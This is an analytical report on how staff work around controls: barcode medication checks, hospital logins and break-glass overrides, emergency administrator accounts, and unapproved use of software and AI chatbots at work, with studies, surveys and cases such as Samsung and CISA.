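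Nurses used at least one workaround in 3,633 of the 5,793 administrations (62.7%), according to van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*. The 2018 abstract, based on the same observations, gives 66% in its conclusion. In 36% of the 3,633 cases, the nurse departed from the basic procedure, for example by not scanning at all. Another 28% involved problems with scanning the patient, such as a missing wristband, and 11% involved the drug scan or an ignored alert.

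Errors were more common when nurses used workarounds, with an adjusted odds ratio of 3.06. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose, with an invented starting rate, that nurses make errors in 10 of every 100 administrations without a workaround. The odds of an error are then 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 3.06 gives odds of 0.34 with a workaround, or about 25 errors in every 100 administrations. Tripling the odds therefore makes errors about two and a half times as common.

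"Adjusted" means that the researchers statistically accounted for some other differences between the administrations. The 95% confidence interval is 2.49 to 3.78, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the link.

Even so, the link does not prove that workarounds cause errors, because something else may cause both. The 2020 analysis found that the odds of a workaround were 5.61 times as high on wards with at least six patients per nurse as on wards with five or fewer, and 3.60 times as high on the evening round as on the morning round. A nurse with too many patients may skip scans and also make more mistakes for other reasons, such as interruptions. Statistical adjustment removes this problem only to the extent that the researchers measured the factors that affect both workarounds and errors.

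Errors can also cause workarounds. If the pharmacy or a colleague puts the wrong dose in a patient's drawer, the barcode may not match, and the nurse then has to work around the check.

Scanning every dose might also have prevented far fewer errors than the odds ratio suggests, because 78% of the errors were omitted doses. Another 8% were drugs that nobody had ordered, and 6% were wrong doses. A barcode match is good at catching a wrong drug, but it cannot catch a drug that the nurse never picks up, although the list on the screen may remind the nurse to give it.

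A stronger test would remove one cause of workarounds on some wards but not others, for example by replacing missing wristbands promptly, and compare error rates between them. In the Dutch results, nurses with more than two years' experience were not significantly less likely to use workarounds than newer nurses, which suggests that lighter workloads may help more than extra training.

### Why Norwegian nurses left drugs unscanned

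Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues (2021) looked more closely at the causes in *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice*. They watched 44 nurses give 884 drugs to 213 patients on two wards of a Norwegian hospital that had recently introduced barcodes. The nurses left 29% of the drugs and 20% of the wristbands unscanned.

Of the 884 drugs, 259 went unscanned, and about three-quarters of those (196) had no barcode. Nurses scanned 625 of the 688 drugs that had one, or 91%. Nurses on these wards had to pack and label many single doses themselves, and a nurse on the previous shift might not have had time to do it. Medicines that patients brought from home had no barcodes.

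Many wristbands went unscanned because of the equipment. The scanners were wired to laptops on bulky carts, so nurses giving only one or two drugs often left the cart in the corridor, where they could scan the drug but not the patient. Several nurses admitted that they did not use the scanners every day, and some said they were using them because of the observers, so scanning rates were probably lower when no one was observing.

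Scanning still prevented serious mix-ups for 11 patients, about 5% of the total, by stopping a nurse from giving a wrong drug that somebody had already put in the patient's drawer. Staff had confused drugs with similar names, such as Lescol, which lowers cholesterol, and Losec, which reduces stomach acid. Mulac and colleagues did not compare error rates with and without barcodes, so their study does not measure how much scanning reduces errors.

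### Whether the check helps despite the workarounds

Three studies compared error rates before and after a hospital introduced barcodes. The best known is Poon, Keohane and colleagues (2010), *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, from a US academic hospital. A trade report, *Hospital medication technology can cut mistakes by tens of 1000s*, gives the study's main results. The second, by Owens and colleagues, is from a US emergency department and is included in a review, Eze, Marufu and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*. The third is Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues (2021), *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*, from six wards of a Dutch university hospital.

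| Hospital | Doses with an error, before and after | Potentially harmful errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| US academic hospital | 11.5%, 6.8% | 3.1%, 1.6% |
| US emergency department | 2.96%, 0.76% | – |
| Dutch university hospital | 19.5%, 15.8% | 3.0%, 0.3% |

The starting error rates differ so much partly because researchers define errors differently. The emergency department's result is also based on few errors, about 20 before the change and 5 after it.

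The Dutch university hospital provides the best evidence that a barcode system can help even when staff often skip the scans. Nurses there scanned only 13.6% of patients and 55.9% of drugs, yet potentially harmful errors fell from 44 in 1,490 administrations to 5 in 1,630.

But scanning may not have caused most of that improvement. The hospital had also installed a machine that packed drugs, mainly tablets, as single labelled doses. Omitted doses fell from 4.6% to 2.0% and wrong doses from 3.8% to 2.1%, while other types of error hardly changed. The scanning system did not check the number of tablets, and nurses scanned only about one patient in seven, so the packing machine probably explains much of the improvement. The study also had no comparison group, and the later observations took place in autumn 2020, when the pandemic had changed hospital work.

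The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care was similarly cautious, concluding in *Scanning medication administration systems* (2021) that scanning probably reduces errors but that much of the evidence is weak. The 2025 review by Eze and colleagues found that a group of "workflow smart technologies" cut the odds of an error by 38%, but only one of the pooled studies in that group tested barcode checks. The others tested such things as infusion pumps and a dose calculator.

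Better evidence would be valuable because medication administration errors are so common. *The impact of Barcode Medication Administration on Patient Safety* (Mahmoud, McErlean and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 37 million such errors a year in English hospitals, 2.8 million of which cause moderate or severe harm. It adds that little is known about what makes barcode systems work. The same research group published its plan for a UK evaluation in November 2025, in *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*.

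On current evidence, a barcode check is probably worth having even if nurses often bypass it. Skipping a scan removes the protection for only that dose, and the next scan can still catch a mistake.

### Getting nurses to scan more often

More than a decade after the first US observations, nurses still use many of the same workarounds. *I know I shouldn't but …* (2025), a study of electronic medication systems, describes nurses who left the computer in the corridor, memorised what to give, and identified patients by bed number.

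Encouragement can get staff to scan more drugs. Researchers in London sent staff on five hospital wards weekly feedback on their scanning. Senior staff delivered the messages, which praised successes and set up a friendly competition. According to Scan4Safety's *Research shows simple feedback dramatically improves NHS staff engagement with barcode scanning*, the share of drugs scanned rose from 15% to 38%. AHRQ PSNet's *Raising the barcode* (2024) notes that the improvement came in the first six weeks and then levelled off for the remaining twelve. The feedback was clearly worthwhile because it cost very little, but nurses still left most drugs unscanned.

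Fixing the system addresses causes of workarounds that encouraging staff cannot. One group of hospitals in the 2008 study replaced the batteries in all its machines. Koppel and colleagues report that changes to equipment and hospital policies reduced several workarounds, though they give no figures. Mulac and colleagues recommend lighter carts and mobile devices, and want drug companies to print a barcode on each individual dose. Nurses would then not have to label doses themselves, and could follow the rule for most of the drugs they had left unscanned.

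Scanning does not always take staff more time overall. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (2025), a review of interview and observation studies, found reports that the extra steps slowed work down, but also that scanning saved time compared with paper. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing* (2026), pharmacists at a children's hospital complained of missing and illegible barcodes but did not want to go back to their old methods. A hospital may therefore face less resistance if it drops a manual check when it introduces a scan.

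### Shared passwords and covered sensors

Hospital computers hold private records, so staff must log in to use them. A clinician may use many computers in a day and get called away from each without warning. Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and spoke to 19 security and computing staff.

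Researchers found passwords on sticky notes in many hospitals. Whole units shared one password for a medical device and taped it to the device. Emergency departments wrote the code for a locked supply room on its door so that clinicians who forgot it could still get emergency supplies. One software vendor gave out stickers for users to write their username and password on and post on the monitor.

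Logging out causes as much trouble as logging in. If a doctor walks away from an open record, a visitor may read it, or a colleague may enter an order for the wrong patient. Some hospitals therefore install sensors that end the session when the user moves away. At one hospital, clinicians put polystyrene cups over the sensors to keep their sessions open. At another, the most junior member of the medical team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard to stop the computers from timing out.

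These workarounds can cause harm. Koppel and colleagues (2015) cite earlier research in which doctors ordered drugs for the wrong patient because a computer still had another patient's record open. A hospital technician also used a doctor's PIN to create fake reports. Koppel and colleagues call workarounds the norm but don't report how often staff share passwords or defeat timeouts.

### One physician's hour and a half

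One physician complained that a clinic's dictation system timed out after five minutes and that each new login took a minute. The physician estimated that logging in took almost 1.5 hours of a 14-hour day.

If each login takes a minute, 1.5 hours is about 90 logins, or one roughly every nine minutes of a 14-hour day. This is only just plausible if the system times out after five idle minutes. Ninety timeouts would need at least 450 idle minutes, and the logins would take another 90. That leaves 300 minutes of use, or a little over three minutes per login. A doctor who dictates a short note after each brief consultation might work this way, but few could do so for 14 hours without a longer break. The estimate is one person's impression, and the true figure may well have been lower.

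Even half as many logins would take 45 minutes a day. Password expiry can also cause longer delays. Some physicians visit a second hospital only once a month, and their passwords may expire between visits. One complained that resetting the password could take as long as treating the patients.

### Badge tap-in and other repairs

With badge tap-in, a clinician holds an ID card against a reader instead of typing a username and password. Another tap can close or lock the session. Because logging in and out is quick, clinicians have much less reason to share a password or cover a sensor.

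If tapping a badge took five seconds, the physician's 90 logins would take 7.5 minutes instead of 90. With 45 logins, the saving would be about 41 minutes. The five seconds is an assumption, and the real saving could be much smaller. Part of the minute the physician spent on each login may have been spent waiting for the program to load, which a badge reader would not speed up. A hospital can measure the saving by timing the same staff before and after the change, from the first tap or keystroke until the patient's record is ready to use.

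A clinician can lend a badge as easily as a password. To reduce that risk, a hospital can also require a PIN at the start of each shift, which adds one slower login a day instead of dozens.

Faster logins would not have prevented some of the workarounds that Koppel and colleagues (2015) describe. At one hospital, nurses had to record the minute a patient entered the operating theatre, which was two minutes' walk from the computer. On paper, they had written the current time plus two minutes before setting off. The new electronic record rejected future times, so nurses stayed logged in with the monitor turned off, took the patient to the theatre, and came back to enter the time. The hospital could have removed the reason for staying logged in by letting nurses enter a time two minutes ahead.

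## Break-glass access: emergency overrides that the rules permit

Hospitals often let staff override the limits on who may open a patient's records, much as nurses can override the barcode check. This is called break-glass access, after the pane people smash to reach a fire alarm. A user who is denied access can state a reason and get in anyway, and the system logs the event for later review. The rules permit this in a real emergency, unlike the forms of circumvention described so far. But staff can also use it every day to get around permissions that don't fit their work.

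### Optimistic security

Designers of access controls usually worry about letting the wrong person in, and Povey (1999) argued in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* that they rarely consider the risk of refusing someone who should have access. In Povey's example, an employee comes in early to print a project proposal and finds that somebody has changed the printer's settings. The employee cannot find the administrator. Employees should not normally edit those settings, but this one will miss a deadline without doing so.

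Povey calls an action "questionable" if it may be legitimate but needs permissions the user does not normally have. An ordinary control refuses such an action, but under Povey's "optimistic" approach the system allows and records it, and an administrator can reverse it afterwards. Only actions that the rules class as dangerous remain blocked. Povey built a prototype for Solaris that logged changes to files and could undo them.

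The approach assumes that most users are trustworthy, that they seldom need to do anything questionable, and that an administrator can repair any damage. Povey thought it could suit health care, where time is short and people work together, better than accounting, where the risk of fraud is too high. But the last assumption fails for medical privacy, because an administrator cannot make someone forget a neighbour's HIV result. An override for reading records therefore has to deter misuse through the fear of getting caught, which depends on somebody checking the log.

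### How a doctor breaks the glass

Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues described a design for a university hospital in Porto, Portugal, in *How to break access control in a controlled manner* (2006). More than 500 doctors used its record system every day. They could read most information about any patient, but only appointed doctors could open especially sensitive material such as HIV results. Everyone else would have to break the glass:

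1. The doctor searches for a patient's information.
2. The system compares the request with the doctor's permissions.
3. If the permissions do not cover it, a warning explains that the doctor may continue but that the system will record every action.
4. The screen stays frozen until the doctor gives up or chooses a reason and goes ahead.
5. The system looks up the doctor's superior and sends a notification.
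6. It logs the notification and whatever the doctor does.

Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues (2009) later turned this into a general model in which a system can answer a request with "grant", "deny" or "break the glass". The administrator decides who may receive the third answer, so the system can still refuse everyone else.

A US health-privacy rule, reproduced by FindLaw, requires hospitals and other organisations covered by the law to have procedures for obtaining necessary electronic records during an emergency. The rule does not mention a break-glass button, so a hospital could presumably comply in another way, such as by keeping an emergency login in a sealed envelope.

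### What people do without an override

The main argument for an override is that rigid permissions can lead to deaths. Brucker and Petritsch's *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* warns of this in health care and disaster management. Another argument is that people without a permitted way in will find one that is harder to supervise. Ferreira and colleagues observed that health workers sometimes entered the medical records room and read whatever was there. Snoopers could be caught only if somebody saw them and became suspicious.

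*Capability Exchange* (Qin, Freebairn and Smith, 2013) gives examples from medication systems. A doctor orders a five-hour course of a drug from 5 pm, but the patient is in dialysis until 6. The old system let the nurse finish at 11, but the new one stops at 10, so the nurse must either withhold the last hour of treatment or act outside the system's authorization. Elsewhere, clinicians entered a one-litre drip bag as 0.85 litres so that the "nearly empty" alarm would sound earlier. This helped prevent the bag from running out, but it could also make the record understate the medication given by 15%.

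A break-glass override at least records who used it and why. When a doctor borrows a colleague's password instead, as many clinicians do, the log shows the colleague's name.

### When the exception becomes the ordinary route

An override can also let a hospital put off correcting its rules, because staff who can get past a false denial in a few seconds have little reason to report it. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined access logs from a Norwegian hospital record system and found that staff used the override too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. Searching the logs for misuse was infeasible because they were enormous and many of the reasons staff gave were uninformative or chosen from a ready-made list. Magnussen and Stavik's master's thesis on access control in Norwegian hospitals likewise found that staff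 used emergency access extensively in everyday work, and that it could override almost every security measure in the systems examined.

The Porto hospital's logs show how an override changed people's behaviour. Portuguese law allows only a defined group of specialists to read genetic information. Until April 2009, other users of the record system could open genetic reports without hindrance. From May 2009 they had to break the glass. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013), in *Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses*, compared the two periods:

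| | November 2007 to April 2009 | May 2009 to December 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Times authorised staff opened a report | 159 | 567 |
| Times other staff opened a report | 842 | 3,071 |
| Times other staff gave up at the warning | No warning | 2,537 |

The warning stopped 45% of the attempts by staff who were not on the hospital's list of people allowed to read the reports. But staff not on the list still accounted for about 84% of all successful openings, almost the same share as before.

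Even the 45% may overstate how often people decided not to look. In 93% of these cases the user closed the browser instead of pressing the button to decline. One of the three heaviest users of the override went ahead 67 times and gave up 67 times in the first two years, perhaps because this person often closed the warning and then tried again.

The reasons staff gave were not much help either. They chose "urgency" for 40% of the overrides and, for another 27%, the statement that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorised group. One heavy user chose that statement for all 131 of their overrides. Another typed 124 times that they had requested the patient's test. Both may have been telling the truth, but a snooper could have given the same answers.

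Overrides have become routine in other parts of hospitals too. Nurses take many medicines from locked, computer-controlled cabinets, and an override lets them do so before a pharmacist has checked the prescription for mistakes. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a 2025 review of research on these cabinets, describes frequent overrides when nothing was urgent. Possible causes included confusion about when overrides were allowed, insufficient training, and queues at the cabinet.

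### The arithmetic of review

Ferreira and colleagues worried in 2006 that managers would receive too many notifications to bother checking them. Suppose a hospital's staff break the glass 20,000 times a month, and 20 of those overrides are misuse. If judging each override takes five minutes, two reviewers who can each spend 60 hours a month on the job can check only 1,440 of them, or about 7%.

- Reviewing every override would take 1,667 hours, or the full-time work of about 11 people.
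- The two reviewers have 120 hours between them, enough for 1,440 overrides, or 7.2%.
- If they choose at random, they will read one or two of the 20 cases of misuse in an average month. The other 18 or 19, about 93%, go unread.

If someone snoops once, there is a 7% chance that reviewers will read that override. If someone snoops ten times in the month, there is a 53% chance that they will read at least one of the overrides. The reviewers must also recognise it as snooping, which is hard if the stated reason is "urgency". If they recognise half the misuse they read, they will catch less than one case a month.

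Magnussen and Stavik's simulation also suggested that a complete audit was unfeasible at a large hospital, and that checking even a few percent of the entries was a very large job. Reviewers also need guidelines from the hospital on what may count as unauthorised access. IMY, Sweden's data protection authority, considers log checks ineffective without them.

A hospital is more likely to catch misuse if it chooses which overrides to review. Software can flag overrides where the employee and patient share a surname, or where the employee breaks the glass far more often than colleagues in the same job. These checks would still miss an employee who looks up one acquaintance with a different surname.

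Reducing the number of overrides works better still. The same two reviewers could read every override if there were 1,440 a month. The Porto hospital averaged about 70 a month for its genetic reports, and reviewing those at five minutes each would take less than six hours. Reviewing every override is therefore realistic when staff need overrides only for a small class of sensitive records, but probably not when they need them for ordinary ones.

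### How snooping comes to light

Reports of snooping in hospitals often leave unclear whether the employee used break-glass or ordinary access. Either way, someone at the hospital has to notice a few improper entries in a log of mostly proper ones.

A review of the record system at CPMC, a hospital in California, found that a pharmacist had inappropriately opened 14 patients' records. According to AAPC, a wider investigation then identified 844 patients whose records the pharmacist might have opened without a proper reason over a year, 830 more than the first review had found. The hospital dismissed the pharmacist, though it had no evidence of malicious intent.

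An old log can still provide evidence of improper access, but it does not help the patient until someone reviews it. In a case described by IPC, the privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, a hospital was already investigating an employee when an audit found that the employee had also read another relative's records in 2009. The hospital reported this in February 2018, more than eight years later.

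A celebrity's record is easier to check because the hospital knows which patient is likely to attract snoopers. In April 2018 the Haga Hospital in the Netherlands reported that staff had looked at the file of a Dutch reality-television star. The law firm Osborne Clarke says 85 of them had no part in the star's treatment. Taylor Wessing's *First Dutch GDPR fine for failing to ensure security of patient files* reports that 197 employees had access to the file, 100 of them unlawfully. The Dutch regulator fined the hospital €350,000 for inadequate security, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Haga Hospital*.

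### Emergency administrator accounts

Companies keep a different kind of break-glass access for their computer systems. Many use Entra ID, a Microsoft service that checks who is signing in and what they may do. If its rules lock out every administrator, nobody can correct the rules. Such a lockout can happen when a phone network fails and no administrator can receive a login code. It can also happen when every administrator needs approval to use their powers, but only an administrator with active powers can give it.

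Microsoft therefore advises each organisation to keep at least two emergency accounts with permanent, full administrative powers:

- Sign-in: the accounts use a physical security key or a digital certificate, and a different method from the one administrators normally use.
- Storage: the keys go in fireproof safes in separate places. Several authorised people can reach them, and the organisation changes the combinations regularly and whenever someone with access leaves.
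- Exemptions: rules that could block a sign-in do not apply to these accounts, because such a rule might block the rescuer too.
- Tests: staff check at least every 90 days that the accounts work.
- Alarms: every sign-in alerts the other administrators, and a review then establishes whether it was a drill, an emergency or misuse.

The tests matter because an account that nobody uses can stop working without anyone noticing. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that, without tests, an organisation may discover during a crisis that its credentials have expired or its alerts have failed.

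These accounts are dangerous in the wrong hands because they combine full powers with exemptions from the rules that restrict everybody else. When an account is shared, the log records the account but not the person using it. Microsoft offers individual emergency accounts as an alternative that improves accountability.

### Two designs with different weaknesses

| | Hospital override | Emergency administrator account |
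|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Hundreds or thousands of clinicians | A few administrators |
| What it opens | A patient's record or report | Control of the organisation's accounts |
| Effort to use it | A few clicks | Fetching a key from a safe |
| Normal use | Can be daily | Drills and rare emergencies |
| Realistic review | Often only a sample | Every sign-in |
| Main danger | Snooping hidden among legitimate use | A stolen key, or an account that fails when needed |

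Two emergency accounts, each tested four times a year, produce about eight expected alerts. Checking them all takes one working day a year if each review takes an hour, and a ninth alert will stand out. Hospital reviewers rarely have so few alerts, so an unexpected one is harder for them to notice.

A hospital cannot lock its emergency credentials in a safe, because a doctor with a bleeding patient has no time to fetch a key. A slower override would also push staff back toward borrowing passwords, so hospitals have to keep overrides rare mainly by reducing the need for them.

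### Making overrides unnecessary

Rostad and Edsberg suggested starting with the informative reasons in the log, because they show which legitimate needs the ordinary permissions fail to cover. In 891 of the 3,071 overrides in the Porto log, the user claimed to belong, or to deserve to belong, to the authorised group. In another 525, the user claimed to be the patient's doctor and to have requested the test. If all these claims were true, correcting the group's membership list and letting doctors read the results of tests they had ordered would have removed 46% of the overrides. The second fix might have required a change in the law, but the hospital could at least have checked the claims against its own records.

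*Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, recommends tailoring permissions more closely to the process of care. Magnussen and Stavik favour a version in which, once a decision is made about a patient's treatment, the staff involved get access to the relevant parts of the record, whichever department they work in. They expect this to save clinicians considerable time now spent unblocking information.

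Qin and colleagues built a prototype that turns approved exceptions into rules. If a doctor orders a 10 mg tablet and the nurse has only 5 mg tablets, the nurse proposes giving two of them. The doctor can approve the change once or approve similar changes in advance, so the next nurse can go ahead without asking. The researchers showed that the software worked but did not test whether clinicians would find it useful.

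Someone still has to decide which exceptions should become rules. A low override count is a good sign only if ordinary permissions are also narrow, because a hospital could eliminate overrides by giving every employee ordinary access to every record.

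## Unapproved software and AI services at work

Employees who cannot get past a control can sometimes move the work somewhere the control does not apply. Suppose a company's email filter blocks large attachments, and arranging the approved file-transfer service takes two days. Without changing the filter, an employee with a deadline uploads the files to a free website from a personal account. This is an example of shadow IT.

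The upload also hides the work from the employer. Unlike disabling a control, uploading the files doesn't change the filter's settings, and the filter's log shows at most one blocked email. The employer doesn't know where the files went, so it can't delete them or close the account when the employee leaves.

### Why staff find their own tools

*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviews 107 academic works published since 2000. It defines shadow IT as software, hardware or services that staff create or use without the IT department's agreement or knowledge. If a sales team runs its own customer database with the IT department's agreement, the paper calls it "business-managed IT". The same database would be shadow IT without that agreement, so an employer can end some shadow IT by finding it and agreeing to it.

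The review sorts the causes into enablers, such as a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser; motivators, such as a report due by five o'clock; and missing barriers, such as the lack of any rule or block. A ban adds a barrier but doesn't remove the chatbot or the deadline.

Raković, Sakal and colleagues, in *Shadow IT*, found that staff mostly turn to unapproved tools for non-routine tasks that the official system has no function for. False denials arise in a similar way, when an access policy has no rule allowing a legitimate but non-routine task.

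Shadow IT can be useful to employers as well as risky. Employees get their work done, and an IT department that discovers a sales team's unapproved database also learns what its own system lacks. *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, a review of 67 studies, describes motives shifting from convenience to keeping the business running, and then to improving how it works.

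This research explains shadow IT better than it measures how common it is. More than half of the 107 works relied on case interviews. Klotz and colleagues cite a finding that 80% of employees use unapproved software, while the review of 67 studies puts adoption at 41% in 2022. The two figures probably measure different things. Klotz and colleagues also report that chief information officers vastly underestimate the extent of shadow IT, as one would expect if staff hide it.

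### Use without permission and use against a ban

Many surveys of "unapproved" AI use group employees who knowingly break a company ban on chatbots with employees who use them without permission but break no specific rule, because their company has never mentioned chatbots.

Outright bans seem to be uncommon. In a survey of 918 employed Americans by the website Omni Calculator (2026), 64% had AI tools that their employer provided or approved, 28% could use AI but had no formal approval, and 5% were completely blocked from using it. Managers often know about unapproved use. In an August 2025 survey of 1,003 employed US adults by the security news site Cybernews, reported by MarketingProfs, 59% used unapproved AI tools and 57% said their direct manager knew and supported it. An IT department may still object, but employees with their manager's support can fairly claim to have had consent.

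The largest academic survey is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). According to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), it covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. More than 32,000 of them were workers.

In the survey, 44% of employees who used AI said they had done so "in ways that contravene policies or guidelines", 13% "rarely" and 31% more often. Forty-eight per cent had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public AI tool, and 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

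Misuse varied with the employer's rules on generative AI:

| Employer's position, as the employee understood it | Employees reporting this | AI users reporting misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 6% | 67% |
| Policy guiding use | 34% | 56% |
| No policy | 41% | 33% |
| Employee did not know | 19% | 38% |

The University of Melbourne and KPMG conclude that bans may be ineffective. The table does not support this, because the last column leaves out everyone who obeyed the ban by not using AI. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 employees use AI under a ban and 70 under a guiding policy. At the rates in the table, about 13 of the first hundred and 39 of the second would misuse AI, so misuse would be about a third as common under the ban. Employees with no policy also have fewer rules to break.

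Prohibitions may deter some people. In the same survey, 27% of employees never used AI at work, and 14% of that group (about 4% of all employees) cited their employer not approving or allowing it as a reason.

### Why vendors' figures run high

*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) draws on industry surveys to describe unapproved AI use as widespread and persistent. Vendors often pay for such surveys. One of the highest figures comes from PagerDuty, which sells software for managing IT failures. It found that 66% of office workers had used AI tools they believed their employer did not permit (Udinmwen, 2026, *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*). This figure comes closer to measuring use against a ban than those from most surveys.

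PagerDuty surveyed the kind of worker most likely to use AI. Technology Decisions' *Majority of office workers use AI at work despite policies* (2026) describes the Australian part of the sample as 250 office professionals at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Including shop assistants, builders and nurses would have lowered the figure.

Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) asked workers aged 15 to 69 whether they had used generative AI in their main job during the previous year. Between September 2024 and July 2025, 22% had, whether or not they had permission. The share was 49% in natural and applied sciences and 5% in manufacturing and utilities.

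By June and July 2025 the Canadian figure for all generative AI use had reached 30%. A month later, Cybernews found that unapproved use of AI tools alone was 59% in the United States. The countries differ, and "AI tools" covers more than generative AI, but unapproved use in the United States is unlikely to have been twice as common as all generative AI use in Canada. The Cybernews sample probably contained a much larger share of computer users than the workforce does.

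Statistics Canada also compared its 22% with the 12% of businesses that reported using AI, and suggested that workers might be adopting it independently of their employers. The gap is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because the 22% is a share of people and the 12% is a share of businesses. If one company with 500 staff uses AI and nine companies with 10 staff each do not, 10% of the businesses use AI, but that company employs about 85% of the workers.

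*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study by IBM, which sells security services, in which one organisation in five had suffered a breach because of unapproved AI. Breaches cost organisations with a lot of unapproved AI an average of $670,000 more. Those organisations may also have been larger, or less careful in other ways, so unapproved AI may not have caused the whole difference.

### Secret use under a ban

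*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, helps explain why people defy a ban. Eight participants worked for companies that prohibited generative AI, and some of them admitted using it secretly. Participants did not want to lose a productivity gain that mattered especially to them because they were blind or had low vision. One described how hard it was to switch windows and find a chat message while a whole meeting waited.

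For such an employee, a ban takes away something close to an accessibility aid. Complying is much harder than it is for a sighted colleague under the same rule, and an employer that considers only the average burden will miss this difference. One participant with some responsibility for other staff had "turned a blind eye" to their AI use when they seemed to use it responsibly and their work improved.

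The study is small and covers only one group, so it can't show how many people defy bans. Participants tried not to leave AI-generated material that could get them into trouble, which suggests that employers would also struggle to count the people who defy bans.

### How Samsung replaced its ban

Samsung staff had permission to use ChatGPT when they caused the company's well-known leaks, although *Detecting Shadow AI* uses Samsung as an example of the dangers of unapproved AI. Fox Business' *Samsung employees reportedly leaked sensitive info on ChatGPT by accident* relays a Korean report of three leaks in the semiconductor division within 20 days of Samsung lifting an earlier ban.

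According to CIO Dive, one employee gave a chatbot faulty source code from a program that downloaded measurement data, hoping for a fix. Another wanted to improve code that identified defective equipment. A third transcribed a recording of a meeting and asked for minutes. These are ordinary tasks that a chatbot does well.

Samsung first limited each prompt to 1,024 bytes, or roughly 170 words of English. This prevented employees from pasting in the transcript of a whole meeting, but a short piece of secret code would still fit. In late April 2023, Samsung banned generative AI in the division that makes phones and appliances, as Kim (2023) reported in *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*.

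Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*, describes a memo in which Samsung threatened employees who broke its security rules with discipline, up to dismissal. Samsung soon added that the ban was temporary and promised to build its own tools for translating and summarising documents. Its worry about leaks was reasonable, because OpenAI could use what people typed into the public version of ChatGPT to train its models. But OpenAI had already said that it would exclude business customers' conversations from training by default.

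The in-house replacement was an AI system called Gauss. By May 2025 Samsung had reportedly relaxed its restrictions on ChatGPT (SamMobile, 2025). In June 2026 the phone and appliance division adopted ChatGPT, Google's Gemini Enterprise and Anthropic's Claude. Kim Hyun-il (2026), in *Samsung Electronics rolls out external generative AI tools companywide*, reports that Samsung chose the three after a trial with about 2,500 employees. Later that month, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced that all Samsung Electronics staff in Korea would also get access, through a business version with controls over data and users.

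Engineers can now ask for help with faulty code under an agreement between the two companies. The code still leaves Samsung, so the company has accepted some of the risk it had tried to eliminate. Samsung still uses Gauss because it connects to the company's internal systems.

Samsung has published no count of secret AI use between 2023 and 2026, so we can't assume that staff defeated its ban by evading it. Some of the pressure to allow outside AI services came from the top. *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (Nam, 2026) reports that the executive chairman had recently called for their wider use. People who own a control don't need to circumvent it when they want what it blocks, because they can change the policy.

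### An exception for the head of CISA

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, blocks ChatGPT by default but can grant exceptions. On 27 January 2026, Politico reported that its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. Senator Chuck Grassley's letter to Gottumukkala (2026) cites the report and an internal review by the Department of Homeland Security.

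The documents were marked "for official use only" but were not classified, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. Officials said Gottumukkala had personally asked for permission to use ChatGPT soon after he arrived in May 2025, when the agency blocked it for most staff. CISA confirmed that he had used it under a temporary exception. The agency said he last used it in mid-July, but Politico reported security warnings as late as the first week of August, according to MeriTalk's *CISA confirms acting director used ChatGPT under short term exception*.

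The agency had approved the access, so this was not shadow IT. The exception let him reach the chatbot, but the public version was still unsafe for restricted documents. A narrower exception could have allowed questions but blocked file uploads. The agency could still see what happened, because his use reportedly set off automatic warnings. Photographing the same documents with a personal phone would probably not have set off any.

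### Whether approved tools reduce unapproved use

If people use shadow IT because approved tools lack functions they need, offering an approved AI service should reduce their use of unapproved ones, but there is very little data on whether it does.

In these surveys, approved and unapproved tools coexist. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of AI users said they used free public tools for work and 42% used tools from their employer, so at least 12% used both. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports a survey for the office-technology company Ricoh in which half of workers used unapproved tools every month, although employers were supplying more AI.

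These results don't show that approved tools fail to reduce unapproved use, since the share might have been two-thirds instead of half without them. New AI tools at work may also lead people who hadn't used AI before to try a public chatbot at home, which would keep the total up even if many earlier users had switched to the approved tools.

A better test would give an approved service to some teams before others and compare how much traffic each team sends to public chatbots. Samsung's trial with 2,500 employees could have allowed this comparison, but the company described it only as a way to choose among services. Network records would miss chatbot use on personal phones, so the test would also need an anonymous survey.

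Whether an approved tool reduces the use of unapproved ones probably depends on how good it is. Samsung's staff had Gauss, and the company still decided they needed a choice of outside services. If an approved tool rejects long documents or lags a year behind the public ones, staff still have much of their original reason to use unapproved tools.

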